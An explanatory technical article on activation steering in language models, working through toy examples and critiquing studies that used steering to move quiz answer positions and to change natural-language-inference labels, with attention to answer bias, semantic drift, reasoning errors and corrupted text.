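# Side effects of activation steering on language models: biased answers, semantic drift, reasoning errors and corrupted text

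## How activation steering works and what can go wrong

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. The weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make models refuse more or fewer requests, agree less readily with the user, or write in a different tone. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the two older ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the computation between input and output. Steering needs little data and adds almost no computation, and switching it off restores the original model.

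Adding a vector meant to make a model more cautious may also make it choose option B whatever the question, wander off the subject, contradict its own reasoning or produce garbled text. These side effects can appear even when the vector does its intended job well, so they are a different problem from weak steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes vectors that work on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts.

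### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written *h*. In Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in many steering experiments, the vectors have 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers.

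Each layer first uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into the current one, then uses a feed-forward network to process each token separately. Inside the model, information moves between tokens only through attention.

After the last layer the model rescales the activation to a standard size (normalisation) and compares it with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison is a dot product, and it yields a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

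p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program that runs the model then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Two measures of quality are calculated from these probabilities, and lower is better for both. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 10 corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

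### The steering vector

Steering changes one step in this process. At a chosen layer, the program replaces the activation *h* with

h′ = h + αv

where *v* is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The later layers then run as usual on the changed activation.

The most common way to get *v* is a difference of means. The experimenter runs the model on examples with and without some trait, records the activations at one layer, averages each group, and subtracts the "without" average from the "with" average. The other common way is to train a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, to tell the two groups apart. The classifier estimates the probability of the trait as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and its weight vector *w* serves as *v*. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*,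 built both kinds of vector to move the correct answer from A to B in quiz questions that a model was writing. They flipped the sign of *w* whenever it pointed away from the B group.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions, even with only four examples. Suppose a toy model has two-number activations. Two examples with the trait give (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two without it give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is *v* = (2, 1). A logistic regression with very little penalty on large weights would instead settle near the direction (1, 1), because that direction leaves the widest gap between the groups.

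Now take a new prompt with activation *h* = (1, 2) and a vocabulary of three tokens: "yes" with stored vector (1, 0), "no" with (0, 1), and a stray symbol "§" with (3, −3). Adding the difference of means at three strengths gives this:

| α | h′ | Logits (yes, no, §) | Probabilities (yes, no, §) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, −3 | 27%, 73%, 0.5% |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 5, 4, 3 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 6 | (13, 8) | 13, 8, 15 | 12%, 0.1%, 88% |

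At α = 2, steering has worked, and "yes" is more likely than "no". At α = 6, nearly all the probability goes to a symbol that had almost none at the start, because the symbol's stored vector aligns closely with *v*. "Yes" and "no" tie at α = 1, so with greedy decoding, moving α from 0.9 to 1.1 barely alters the probabilities but changes the printed answer from "no" to "yes".

Real models have more layers and a normalisation step after the edit, so their logits do not increase linearly. But the rise and fall of "yes" still occurs. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived this pattern for a simplified model and found it in real ones too.

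### Where the method came from

Ostermann and colleagues trace activation steering to image generators, where researchers could change a facial expression by moving along one direction in the model's internal space. For language models, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) introduced vectors meant to make a frozen model reproduce a particular sentence. Gradient descent had to find a separate vector for each sentence.

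In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a steering vector without a search. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference during a new run. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

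A steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, usually cited in later papers as Rimsky et al., 2024) averages over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, A or B, where one letter represents the behaviour and the other its opposite. Most of the later experiments use this method or a close variant.

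A steering vector computed as a difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups, including differences unrelated to the trait the experimenter has in mind. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that activations at the answer letter always separate by letter, whatever the behaviour. If the answer showing the behaviour were labelled A more often than B, the average difference would include some preference for the letter A itself.

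### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Steering at an early layer leaves more of the network to act on the change, while a late layer is closer to the output. Most experimenters steer somewhere in the middle, but the best depth varies. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched every layer of four models for seven behaviours. Steering worked best between layers 11 and 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and between layers 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered towards concepts such as Paris and got the best results about four fifths of the way through the network. Wu, Zhao and Chen scored the probability of concept words, whereas Raj scored choices between two answers, which may explain some of the difference.

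The choice of which tokens to steer varies even more. Tang and colleagues steered a single token near the end of the question, before the model had written any options. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered every token of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues steered every token after the prompt but none in it.

These choices differ in how strongly they affect the output. Steering one prompt token affects the answer only through attention, since it doesn't directly change the activations at later tokens. Steering every generated token repeats the change hundreds of times in a long answer. Some experimenters also steer many layers at once, so a single value of α covers an addition at each of those layers.

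### Choosing the strength

Tang and colleagues raised α as far as 400. Raj tried nine values between −2 and 2, including 1.5. It would be natural to conclude that the first experiment pushed a couple of hundred times harder, and the conclusion would be worthless. What moves the activation is α times the length of *v*, and what counts as a large move depends on the length of *h*. A comparison needs the ratio of the two, the relative strength:

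η = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where the double bars stand for length. Raj reports this ratio next to the raw α, using the average length of the steering vectors at a layer and the average length of the unsteered activations there.

The same α can produce very different pushes, depending on the lengths of the steering vector *v* and the activation. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that handles both images and text, activations at three neighbouring layers had average lengths of roughly 244 to 391, and the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. With round figures of 300 for the activation and 45 for the vector, α = 1.5 gives a push 67.5 units long, so η is about 0.23. With α = 400, the push is sixty times as long as the activation, and little of the original content could survive. But if *v* were only 0.15 units long, α = 400 would give η = 0.2, a slightly gentler push than α = 1.5 gives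 with the longer vector.

Tang and colleagues don't report the length of their vector, so readers can't calculate how large a change their multiplier of 400 makes. The vector is plausibly short, because it comes from two groups of question stems that differ only in where the right answer will later appear, and the averages of those groups may be very close together.

Papers also scale *v* differently. With a raw difference of means, α = 1 moves the activation by the average gap between the two groups. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales *v* to length one, so α is the distance moved. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also does this, but then multiplies *v* by the length of each token's activation, so α is the relative strength. The length of a raw classifier vector depends partly on how heavily training penalised large weights, which has nothing to do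 with the size of activations.

Comparing models at the same raw α can produce false findings. Wu and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of different sizes, using a standard recipe, and larger models seemed easier to steer, up to 14 billion parameters. However, the ratio of vector length to activation length varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across models with no clear pattern, so the relative strength of the steering differed too. The trend disappeared when they expressed strength as a share of activation length and chose the layer and strength on separate data. It also disappeared when they corrected other parts of the recipe, such as how they scored success, so the difference in relative strength was one of several causes.

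Measuring steering strength relative to the model's activations makes experiments comparable, but it does not show which strengths are safe. *FearCaut-Qwen* argues against using the full activation length as the unit, because one unit would be about seven times larger than any contrast in the data and would produce degenerate text. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales steering with activation length, which in a small model was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore steered about 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

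Researchers noticed early on that strong steering lowers the quality of a model's output. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made the writing worse, so they used only small ones. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues measured the loss in *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024). They added a vector at every token and at layers 2 to 22 of Llama 2 7B Chat to make it resist requests for harmful help. At strengths high enough to improve safety, the model in some cases lost about one point on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation graded by GPT-4. They likened this to halving the computing power used for the model's original training.

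Milder settings can also degrade a model. Raj selected strengths that kept the estimated drop on each of three standard benchmarks to at most three percentage points, but perplexity on Wikipedia text still rose by 6.63% on average.

### Four kinds of failure

A benchmark score or perplexity figure shows that a model's output got worse, but not how. An invented question can illustrate four kinds of failure worth distinguishing. Suppose a model is asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 50 minutes, with the options A (14:50), B (15:00) and C (15:10). The unsteered baseline, which is the same model with the same prompt and decoding settings but no added vector, answers B. The baseline matters because models also make mistakes without steering.

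Answer bias is a shift towards one label or option regardless of the question's content. The steered model wrongly answers C, and when the options are swapped so that C reads 15:00, the correct answer, it still answers C. A careless evaluator would give it credit for the second answer. A single answer changed by this bias is called a label flip.

In semantic drift, the output stays fluent, but its subject, the question it answers or its claims move away from what the user asked. For example, a model asked when a train arrives might write a clear, accurate paragraph about how the railways introduced standard time without giving the arrival time.

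A reasoning error under steering occurs when steering makes the model's reasoning false or stops it from supporting the conclusion, while the text stays readable and on topic. For example, the model correctly writes that fifty minutes after 14:10 is 15:00, then concludes that the train arrives at 15:10.

Decoding corruption is damage to the token sequence itself, in the form of stray symbols, repetition loops, or text unrelated to the prompt. For example, the model might write "The train arrives at 15:§§ the the the" and continue this way until it reaches its length limit.

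The categories overlap because the model writes one token at a time and every token becomes context for all the later ones. Suppose the steered model begins by restating the problem and writes "60 minutes" instead of "50 minutes" because steering changed one digit. Every later step can still follow correctly from that mistake. The model adds an hour to 14:10, gets 15:10 and picks C. Someone who saw only the letter might suspect answer bias, even though the full answer contains correct arithmetic on a misstated problem. Turning the vector off right after that digit would probably not correct the answer, since the 60 is now part of the text that the model continues from.

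## Moving the correct answer in generated quiz questions

Tang and colleagues tried to use steering to make a small quiz-writing model put the correct answer at B instead of A. The experiment produced all four kinds of failure. Some steered questions came out as intended, but others were about a different subject, had four wrong options, or contained stray symbols.

### The task and the score

Language models that write multiple-choice questions spread the correct answers unevenly across the answer positions. Tang and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with three billion parameters, for questions in mathematics, chemistry, biology, history and geography. The model marked A as correct in 47.1% of them, where an even spread would give 25%. A short program can balance a quiz by shuffling the options afterwards. The steering experiment had the more theoretical aim of finding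 out whether activations already determine the correct answer's position before the model writes any options.

Activations from the question stem, which is the question without its options, showed some sign of encoding the position of the correct answer. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on these activations. The probes predicted the position better than random guessing and better than always naming the most common letter. They generally did best near the end of the stem and, in this model, at layers 14 to 16.

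But a probe can predict the position of the correct answer even if the model hasn't planned it. Under the standard prompt, the model's bias score for history was 1.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.5, which corresponds to about 80% of the answers being in one position. For biology the score was 0.19, close to an even spread. An activation that encodes only "this is a history question" would therefore help a probe predict the letter. Tang and colleagues ran their main probes on questions from a different prompt, which asked for balanced answers, and that may have narrowed the gap between subjects. They also found that smaller models struggled to follow that instruction. If the steering vector captured some of the imbalance, adding the vector would affect the subject of a question as well as the position of its answer.

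The researchers took 200 questions that the unsteered model had written with A as the answer. Their steering vector was the difference in means between stems whose answer ended up at B and stems whose answer ended up at A. They added it to one token of each stem, either the last or the second-to-last, and the model then continued writing. They repeated this with different layers and strengths, and with a classifier's weights as the vector. They used greedy decoding, so each setting gives one output per question.

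The score was the share of these questions whose marked answer changed from A to B. The original letter, which Tang and colleagues call the ground truth, is only what the model wrote in the answer field, and nobody had to confirm that it was correct. A steered question likewise counts as a success if its answer field contains B, even if option B is wrong or the question no longer makes sense.

### How much of the shift depends on the direction

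The best result came from the difference of means, added to the second-last token at layer 13 with α = 400. It moved 22.2% of the answers from A to B. (No whole number of questions out of 200 gives exactly 22.2%, but 44 out of 198 does, so perhaps two outputs were unusable.)

Part of that shift is unrelated to answer positions. The researchers also added three random vectors, each rescaled to the same length as the real one. At the larger strengths, these moved an average of 8 to 10% of the answers from A to B. Subtracting that from the total shift leaves 12.2 to 14.2 percentage points that depend on the vector's direction, or 55 to 64% of the total.

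Greedy decoding may help explain why a vector with no information about answer positions still moves some answers, because it can turn tiny differences between logits into different words. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, which round numbers differently because they split their bits differently between range and precision. Between 49% and 100% of the outputs changed, depending on the model and the test. The changes tended to begin at a step where the two most probable tokens were almost tied. The difference in rounding changed which token was chosen, and the rest of the text followed from it.

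That study included Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On school mathematics problems, the change of format altered whether the model's final answer was correct in only 2% of cases, so near-ties don't automatically produce different answers. But a mathematics problem has one right answer, which differently worded solutions can still reach. When a model invents a quiz question, no answer is fixed in advance, so if the first option it writes changes, the correct option may well end up in a different position.

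The gap between the real vector and the random ones is too large to be luck in the choice of questions. With 200 questions, the usual 95% margin is about 6 points either side of 22.2%, and about 4 points either side of 9%. Selection is a bigger concern, because layer 13 and α = 400 were the best of a search over layers, strengths and two token positions, and the best of many noisy results tends to be somewhat too high. Tang and colleagues report no test of the winning setting on fresh questions. Raj did run such a test for other behaviours, and the effects held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets of data. The inflation here may also be small, but no one has measured it.

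A bigger problem is that random vectors are a weak baseline. Llama-3.2-3B's activations have 3,072 entries, and a random direction in a space that large will mostly miss the directions that affect the later layers. A vector computed from real activations is likely to disturb the model more, whatever it represents. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with vectors meant to make them perform a particular task, and compared these with other vectors of equal length. In the Qwen model, the task vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three vectors from other structured comparisons had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. In the Llama model, none of the comparison vectors came close to the task vector.

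Tang and colleagues used only random vectors as controls. Harder tests would have been a difference of means between, for example, history and biology question stems, or a vector computed after shuffling the A and B labels, which Raj used as one control. Until someone runs these tests, the 12 to 14 points are better read as an upper estimate of the vector's specific effect on answer position.

### Answers that moved to C or D

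The difference-of-means vector for changing the correct answer from A to B also moved some answers to C or D. At layers 11 to 14, Tang and colleagues report "off-target" changes of 3 to 6%. This figure is the average of the rates for C and D, so the total share of questions that moved to either one is twice as large, 6 to 12%.

They compare this with a target shift of "up to 16%", but don't explain why that figure is lower than the 22.2% they give elsewhere. There was one unwanted move for every 1.3 to 2.7 intended ones using the 16% figure, or for every 1.9 to 3.7 using 22.2%. The classifier's weights did worse. At the last token they produced a similar shift towards B, but the average off-target rate was above 10%, so more than 20% of the questions moved to C or D, which is more than moved to B.

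The researchers don't report how often random vectors moved answers to C and D. If the rate was 8 to 10% for each letter, random vectors scramble the answers, and the real vector adds moves to B and prevents some moves to other letters. If random vectors moved hardly any answers to C or D, then this model's answers tend to move to B when something disturbs it.

### Why it took a multiplier of 400

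Tang and colleagues adapted their method from *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), which used it to change rhymes. Maar and colleagues gave a model the first line of a couplet and steered one token at the end of that line. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for lines with one rhyme and for lines with another. In most of the 23 models they tested, steered couplets ended on the new rhyme about as often as unsteered ones rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme also changed to fit the new ending.

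They did this by adding 1.5 times the average gap between the two groups. Tang and colleagues added 400 times the gap and moved 22.2% of the answers. This comparison doesn't depend on the unreported length of their vector, since both experiments use the gap as the unit.

If the gap between A stems and B stems contained a plan for the answer's position, adding it once or twice should already have moved many answers. Perhaps position leaves only a faint trace in the average, so it takes a huge multiplier to have an effect. Or perhaps adding 400 times the gap works in some other way, such as by changing what the question is about. The examples below suggest that at least some of the answers moved in this way.

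Steering the last token of the stem had a weaker and less regular effect than steering the one before it. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the last token is usually a question mark, whose activation varies little between questions, so a vector computed there contains little information. Maar and colleagues found a similar difference in two of their models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where steering the line break after the first line worked slightly less well than steering the word before it. They suggest that later tokens can still attend directly to the unsteered word and so get some of the original information. This explanation could apply equally well to the question mark. Steering both tokens together would help to decide between the two explanations, because if later tokens are getting information from the unsteered token, steering both should work better than steering either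 one alone.

### The published examples

Tang and colleagues show seven questions before and after steering and describe an eighth kind of case in words. In every row of this table, the model marked the first option as correct before steering and the second option after.

| Subject of the original question | Options before steering | Options after steering | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
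| Study of organisms and their environment | Ecology, Biology, Environmental science, Conservation biology | Biology, Ecology, Conservation biology, Evolutionary biology | Position control |
| How cells become specialised | Differentiation, Proliferation, Apoptosis, Transdifferentiation | Differentiation, Proliferation, Apoptosis, Senescence | Semantic drift |
| World's largest desert | Sahara, Gobi, Mojave, Atacama | Africa, Asia, North America, South America | Task replacement |
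| Moving from one city to another | Migration, Immigration, Emigration, Internal migration | Intra-urban migration, Inter-urban migration, Suburbanization, Urbanization | Semantic refinement |
| Heat released when a substance melts | Heat of fusion, Latent heat, Enthalpy change, Specific heat capacity | The same four | Label flip |
| World's largest island | Greenland, Borneo, New Guinea, Madagascar | Arctic Ocean, Southern Ocean, Indian Ocean, Pacific Ocean | Semantic incoherence |
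| Solve cos(q) = 0.5 | 30°, 45°, 60°, 90° | 90°, 180°, 270°, 360° | Incorrect reasoning |

The ecology question is the only clean success. The question's wording stayed the same, "Ecology" moved to second position, and the marked answer moved with it. Steering also replaced one wrong option with another, which does no harm.

In the desert example, the steered question asks for the largest continent, and the correct answer, Asia, is at B. The new question is fine for a quiz, and arguably better than the original, since the largest desert is Antarctica if cold deserts count. But the model wrote a different question whose answer happened to be at B, instead of moving the original question's correct answer from A to B. This is semantic drift, though the score counts it as a success.

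Steering also seems unlikely to have caused this. The vector goes in at the end of the stem, after the model has already written "What is the world's largest", and an edit to a later token can't change earlier words. In two of the other examples, the model does seem to have rewritten the stem from about the steered token onwards. The question about cells is unchanged up to "become" and then continues ungrammatically with "divide and form new tissues". The question about cities is unchanged up to "another", where the model added "cities" before the question mark.

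The desert question departs from the original at the fourth word, and Tang and colleagues don't explain how. Their prompt asks for 40 questions in one list. If they steered questions inside such a list, changing one question could have altered all the later ones, and the desert and continent questions may just have the same position in two different lists. "Task replacement" would then be the wrong description, because the steered model would never have had the original question to replace.

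The question about cells shows a third way to move the correct answer to B. The first three options stayed in place, and the stem changed so that the second, "Proliferation", more or less fitted it. In the question about cities, all four options changed. The label "semantic refinement" only partly fits this question, which now contains a grammatical mistake but has a more exact answer than before. Someone who moves from one city to another is an inter-urban migrant, while the original options included both "Migration" and "Internal migration", either of which would have been correct.

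### The three cases marked as wrong

Tang and colleagues classify the last three rows of the table as failures and mark each steered answer as incorrect. Of the three, only the steered answer to the island question is clearly incorrect.

Before steering, the model generated a question about the world's largest island and correctly marked Greenland as the answer. After steering, it generated the same question but gave four oceans as options, so none was correct. The options would suit a question about the largest ocean, but the answer to that would be the Pacific, at D, and the model marked the Southern Ocean, at B. The most likely explanation is that steering changed the subject of the options and also pushed the model towards marking B regardless of the option's content.

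The model got the cosine question wrong even before steering. It marked 30°, whose cosine is about 0.87, although the correct answer, 60°, was at C. Steering removed the correct option, leaving 90°, 180°, 270° and 360°, with cosines of 0, −1, 0 and 1, and the model marked 180°.

Tang and colleagues call this incorrect reasoning and suggest that steering may distort "latent reasoning trajectories". This example is the weakest of their four demonstrations. Their prompt told the model not to include explanations, so neither version contains a derivation that would show whether steering disrupted the reasoning. The example does show that the options no longer include the correct answer after steering, which also happened with the island question.

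In the question about melting, only the answer marked correct changed, from "heat of fusion" to "latent heat". The wording and the four options stayed the same. Tang and colleagues count "latent heat" as wrong. But latent heat is the heat a substance absorbs or releases as it changes state, and the heat of fusion is the latent heat of melting. A strict examiner would prefer "heat of fusion" because it is more specific, but "latent heat" is defensible. The question is faulty in any case, because a melting substance absorbs heat rather than releasing it.

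The example still shows a label flip, though not that steering made the answer worse. The letter changed while the content stayed identical, as one would expect from a push towards B. Later experiments show more directly that steering can favour a label over the content behind it.

Flaws like these are common in questions that models write without any steering. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports that about two thirds of the questions generated for data science courses did not meet the teachers' objectives. Some had no correct option, like the steered cosine question, and others had more than one defensible option, like the melting question. Measuring the damage from steering fairly would therefore require grading the unsteered questions by the same standard and comparing the two error rates.

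### No rates for the failures

Tang and colleagues don't give error rates for either set of questions. They present the failures as examples and don't say how many of the answers that moved to B resemble the ecology question and how many resemble the island question. Both kinds count equally toward the 22.2%, so the share of questions that steering turned into usable ones with the correct answer at B is unknown and probably below 22.2%.

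The printed examples also don't include any question whose answer stayed at A, although this must have happened in about two thirds of the questions or more. Some of these questions may also have changed subject or lost their correct option, but that would not affect the score, which depends only on the letter.

The steering results also come from a single small model with greedy decoding. Sampling several versions of each question would have shown whether steering makes B more likely for all questions or only changes the answer position when the options were already almost equally likely. Larger models might respond differently. Tang and colleagues measured answer positions in 10 language models and found that they varied considerably, with the Qwen and DeepSeek models tending to favour B even without steering.

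### Stray symbols

The remaining failure is decoding corruption. Tang and colleagues report, without printing an example, that steering sometimes produced abnormal or meaningless symbols at the steered position, while the text after it stayed largely coherent. They attribute this to the vector temporarily pushing the activation off the activation manifold, the region that ordinary inputs occupy, after which the model partly recovered.

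Tang and colleagues did not test this. A test would compare steered activations with ordinary ones and check whether the symbols appear when the two differ most. Even a rough comparison would have been informative. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which steers models on moral questions, reports that 94.2% of the entries in its steered activations stayed within three standard deviations of their usual values. Tang and colleagues give no such figure for α = 400.

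The pattern they describe could also have a simpler explanation. They steered one token, and the activation at that token directly determines the logits for the next one. A large enough push can give a strange symbol the highest logit, as in the toy example with "§". Later tokens are not steered, and the change reaches them only through attention, so the text could return to normal whether or not the steered activation had left the manifold.

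## Answer bias mistaken for better logic

The label flip in the quiz question about melting was easy to spot because nothing else changed. On a test where one label is always correct, flipping to that label produces a perfect score. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes such a case. A steering vector seemed to correct a logical weakness in a small model, but it mostly made the model answer "contradiction".

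### A model that always answers "entailment"

The task is natural language inference, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment) or false (contradiction). Yuan and Vlachos generated questions from templates and from facts in Wikidata, a public database. The table lists the four kinds of rule relevant here, and its last column shows how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with one billion parameters, performed without steering.

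| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob | Bob is a friend of Alice | Entailment | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Charlie | Alice is taller than Charlie | Entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob | Alice is married to Alice | Contradiction | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob, and Bob is next to Charlie | Alice is next to Charlie | Contradiction | 0% |

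(The label in the last row is debatable. If the three sit in a row, Alice isn't next to Charlie, but at a round table for three she is. The test has no label for "can't tell". "Entailment" is wrong either way.)

The model answered "entailment" to nearly every question, which makes it look as if it had mastered two rules and never learned the other two. "Entailment" was the correct label for 11,427 of the 16,384 questions, so a program that always gave that answer would score 69.7%. The model scored 69.6% and got none of the 4,957 contradictions right. Renaming the labels "Yes" and "No", or "A" and "B", made no difference.

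A constant answer also makes other breakdowns of the score misleading. The model scored 99.5% on questions with longer chains of reasoning and about 50% on questions with unfamiliar names. Yuan and Vlachos take such differences as a sign that the model's reasoning depends on how familiar the names and relations are. But if a model always answers "entailment", its score on each group equals the share of questions labeled "entailment", so the gap probably reflects only the mix of labels.

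They also describe the blind spot as widespread, because 12 of the 18 models they tested caught fewer than 1% of the contradictions in a larger set. But five of those 12 got fewer than 5% of all the questions right, when always giving the same label would have scored about 50%. Those five almost certainly gave replies that the scoring program couldn't read, which is a different problem from bad logic.

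### How the vector reached 100%

Yuan and Vlachos built their steering vector at layer 13 of the model's 16. They took the difference between the model's mean activations on 100 contradiction questions that it got right after seeing worked examples and on 100 that it got wrong.

Both groups contain only contradiction questions, but the activations come from the end of the answer, where the model had written "contradiction" in the first group and "entailment" in the second. The difference between the groups therefore includes the difference between those two words. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound. It will arise in any two-label task where the model's failures are all of one kind.

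They scaled the vector to length one and added 1.5 times that vector at every generated token. At first they switched it on only for the two failing rules. Accuracy on those two rules rose to 100%, and accuracy on the other two did not drop.

Neither result is much evidence of better logic. Every question under the failing rules has the same correct label, so answering "contradiction" every time would also score 100%. The vector did not harm performance on the other rules because it was turned off for them. Yuan and Vlachos acknowledge this and use the setup only as a best case, since a real user cannot know in advance which questions need the vector.

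### Leaving the vector on

Their main test, cross-rule transfer, removes that protection. The experimenter finds related rules on which the unsteered model scores at least 95%, applies the vector to them, and counts the new errors by label. A model with better logic would still answer these questions correctly. If the vector only favours one label, accuracy will fall and the new errors will carry that label.

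Steering cut Llama's accuracy on 500 entailment questions from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298. Five fresh samples of questions gave nearly the same result. Accuracy was also similar when tokens were drawn at random instead of by greedy decoding (38.6%), and when the vector was computed from the main axis of variation in the activations instead of a difference of means (44.2%). Yuan and Vlachos also built a vector from failures on MNLI, a standard collection of more natural sentence pairs. That vector cut accuracy to 35.4% on questions where the model had scored at least 95%.

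They describe this as damage to the model's native competence. The data don't establish that, because a model that almost always answers "entailment" can score 99.6% on entailment questions without understanding them. The model may have lacked this competence before steering. The test still shows that steering didn't repair the model's logic, since a model with repaired logic would get both kinds of question right, and the steered model didn't.

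The 95% threshold is a weak filter, however. A model that always gives the same answer passes it easily. A vector that has no effect would also pass, and the protocol would classify it as a genuine repair. Choosing a set of rules that requires both labels would address the constant answers, and reporting the result next to the accuracy on the failing rules would reveal when a vector has no effect.

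Pushing a model towards one label can also raise its score. Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct answered "contradiction" too often on the entailment questions, and its own steering vector pushed it towards "entailment". False contradictions fell from 270 to 129 out of 500, and accuracy rose from 45.2% to 74.2%. Yuan and Vlachos don't count this as a proper transfer test because the model's accuracy started far below 95%.

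### Why the vector works as a bonus for one label

The logits explain how a vector can favour a label regardless of the question. Let W_U be the matrix that holds the stored vector of every token in the vocabulary. Leaving normalisation aside, the logits are z = hW_U + b, where *b* is a fixed offset for each token. Adding αv to the final activation gives

z′ = (h + αv)W_U + b = z + αvW_U

The added term, αvW_U, doesn't contain *h*, so it is the same for every question. To choose between two labels, only the gap between their logits matters. With *w*꜀ and *w*ₑ as the stored vectors for "contradiction" and "entailment",

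z′꜀ − z′ₑ = (z꜀ − zₑ) + β, where β = αv · (w꜀ − wₑ)

So β is a constant bonus for "contradiction". Yuan and Vlachos derive this for a vector along w꜀ − wₑ, but any vector with a positive dot product with that direction gives a bonus that is the same for every question. A vector that also points in other directions will change the logits of other words too.

A toy model with two-number activations shows the effect of such a bonus. Let the stored vector be (1, 0) for "entailment" and (0, 1) for "contradiction", and let *v* = (−1, 1). Then β = 2α, and each question's activation is also its pair of logits. The last four columns show the probability of "contradiction".

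| Hypothesis | Correct label | Logits before steering (entailment, contradiction) | α = 0 | α = 0.75 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is a friend of Alice | Entailment | 6, 2 | 2% | 8% | 27% | 73% |
| Alice is taller than Charlie | Entailment | 5, 3 | 12% | 38% | 73% | 95% |
| Alice is married to Alice | Contradiction | 5, 4 | 27% | 62% | 88% | 98% |

Without steering, the toy model always answers "entailment" and gets two questions out of three right. At α = 2.5 it always answers "contradiction" and gets one right. At α = 1.5 it wrongly rejects the claim about height but still accepts the one about friendship, because the friendship question started with a bigger gap. Differences in the starting gap would also explain why steering left 202 of Llama's 500 answers unchanged.

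At α = 0.75 all three answers are correct, even though the vector adds the same 1.5 points to the gap on every question. This works because the logits already separated the false hypothesis from the true ones, and the model was just too biased towards "entailment". Adding a constant to the gap can therefore improve accuracy on a mixed set of questions without improving the model's reasoning.

In the real model the match is only approximate, because three more layers and a normalisation step follow layer 13, and normalisation divides by the activation's length, which varies between questions. Still, other experiments suggest that vectors often have a fairly consistent effect on the output. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared vectors added at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that, except at the last layer, they shifted the final activation in similar directions on average.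 *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) projected steering directions through W_U to measure how much weight they gave the target token. This measure predicted which concepts could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

Other vectors work less directly. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examined a layer-10 vector that makes a reasoning model backtrack and write words such as "Wait". When projected through the unembedding matrix W_U, the vector didn't favour backtracking words enough to explain the behaviour. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a given vector is a word bonus. Yuan and Vlachos leave the most direct measurement, the angle between their vector and w꜀ − wₑ, to future work.

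### Replacing the vector with a plain bonus

They instead dropped the vector and added a fixed bonus of 3 to the target label's logit, chosen to match the shift from steering. They compared the two methods on 100 questions from each of three other tests: CLUTRR (family relationships), SpartQA (positions of objects) and ProntoQA (chains of deduction). Llama's scores were identical under both methods.

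| Test | Unsteered | Steering vector | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SpartQA | 71% | 29% | 29% |
| ProntoQA | 54% | 46% | 46% |

In each row the unsteered and steered scores add up to 100%, because the model switched from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction". On CLUTRR all 100 answers changed but the accuracy stayed at 50%, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that steering had done nothing.

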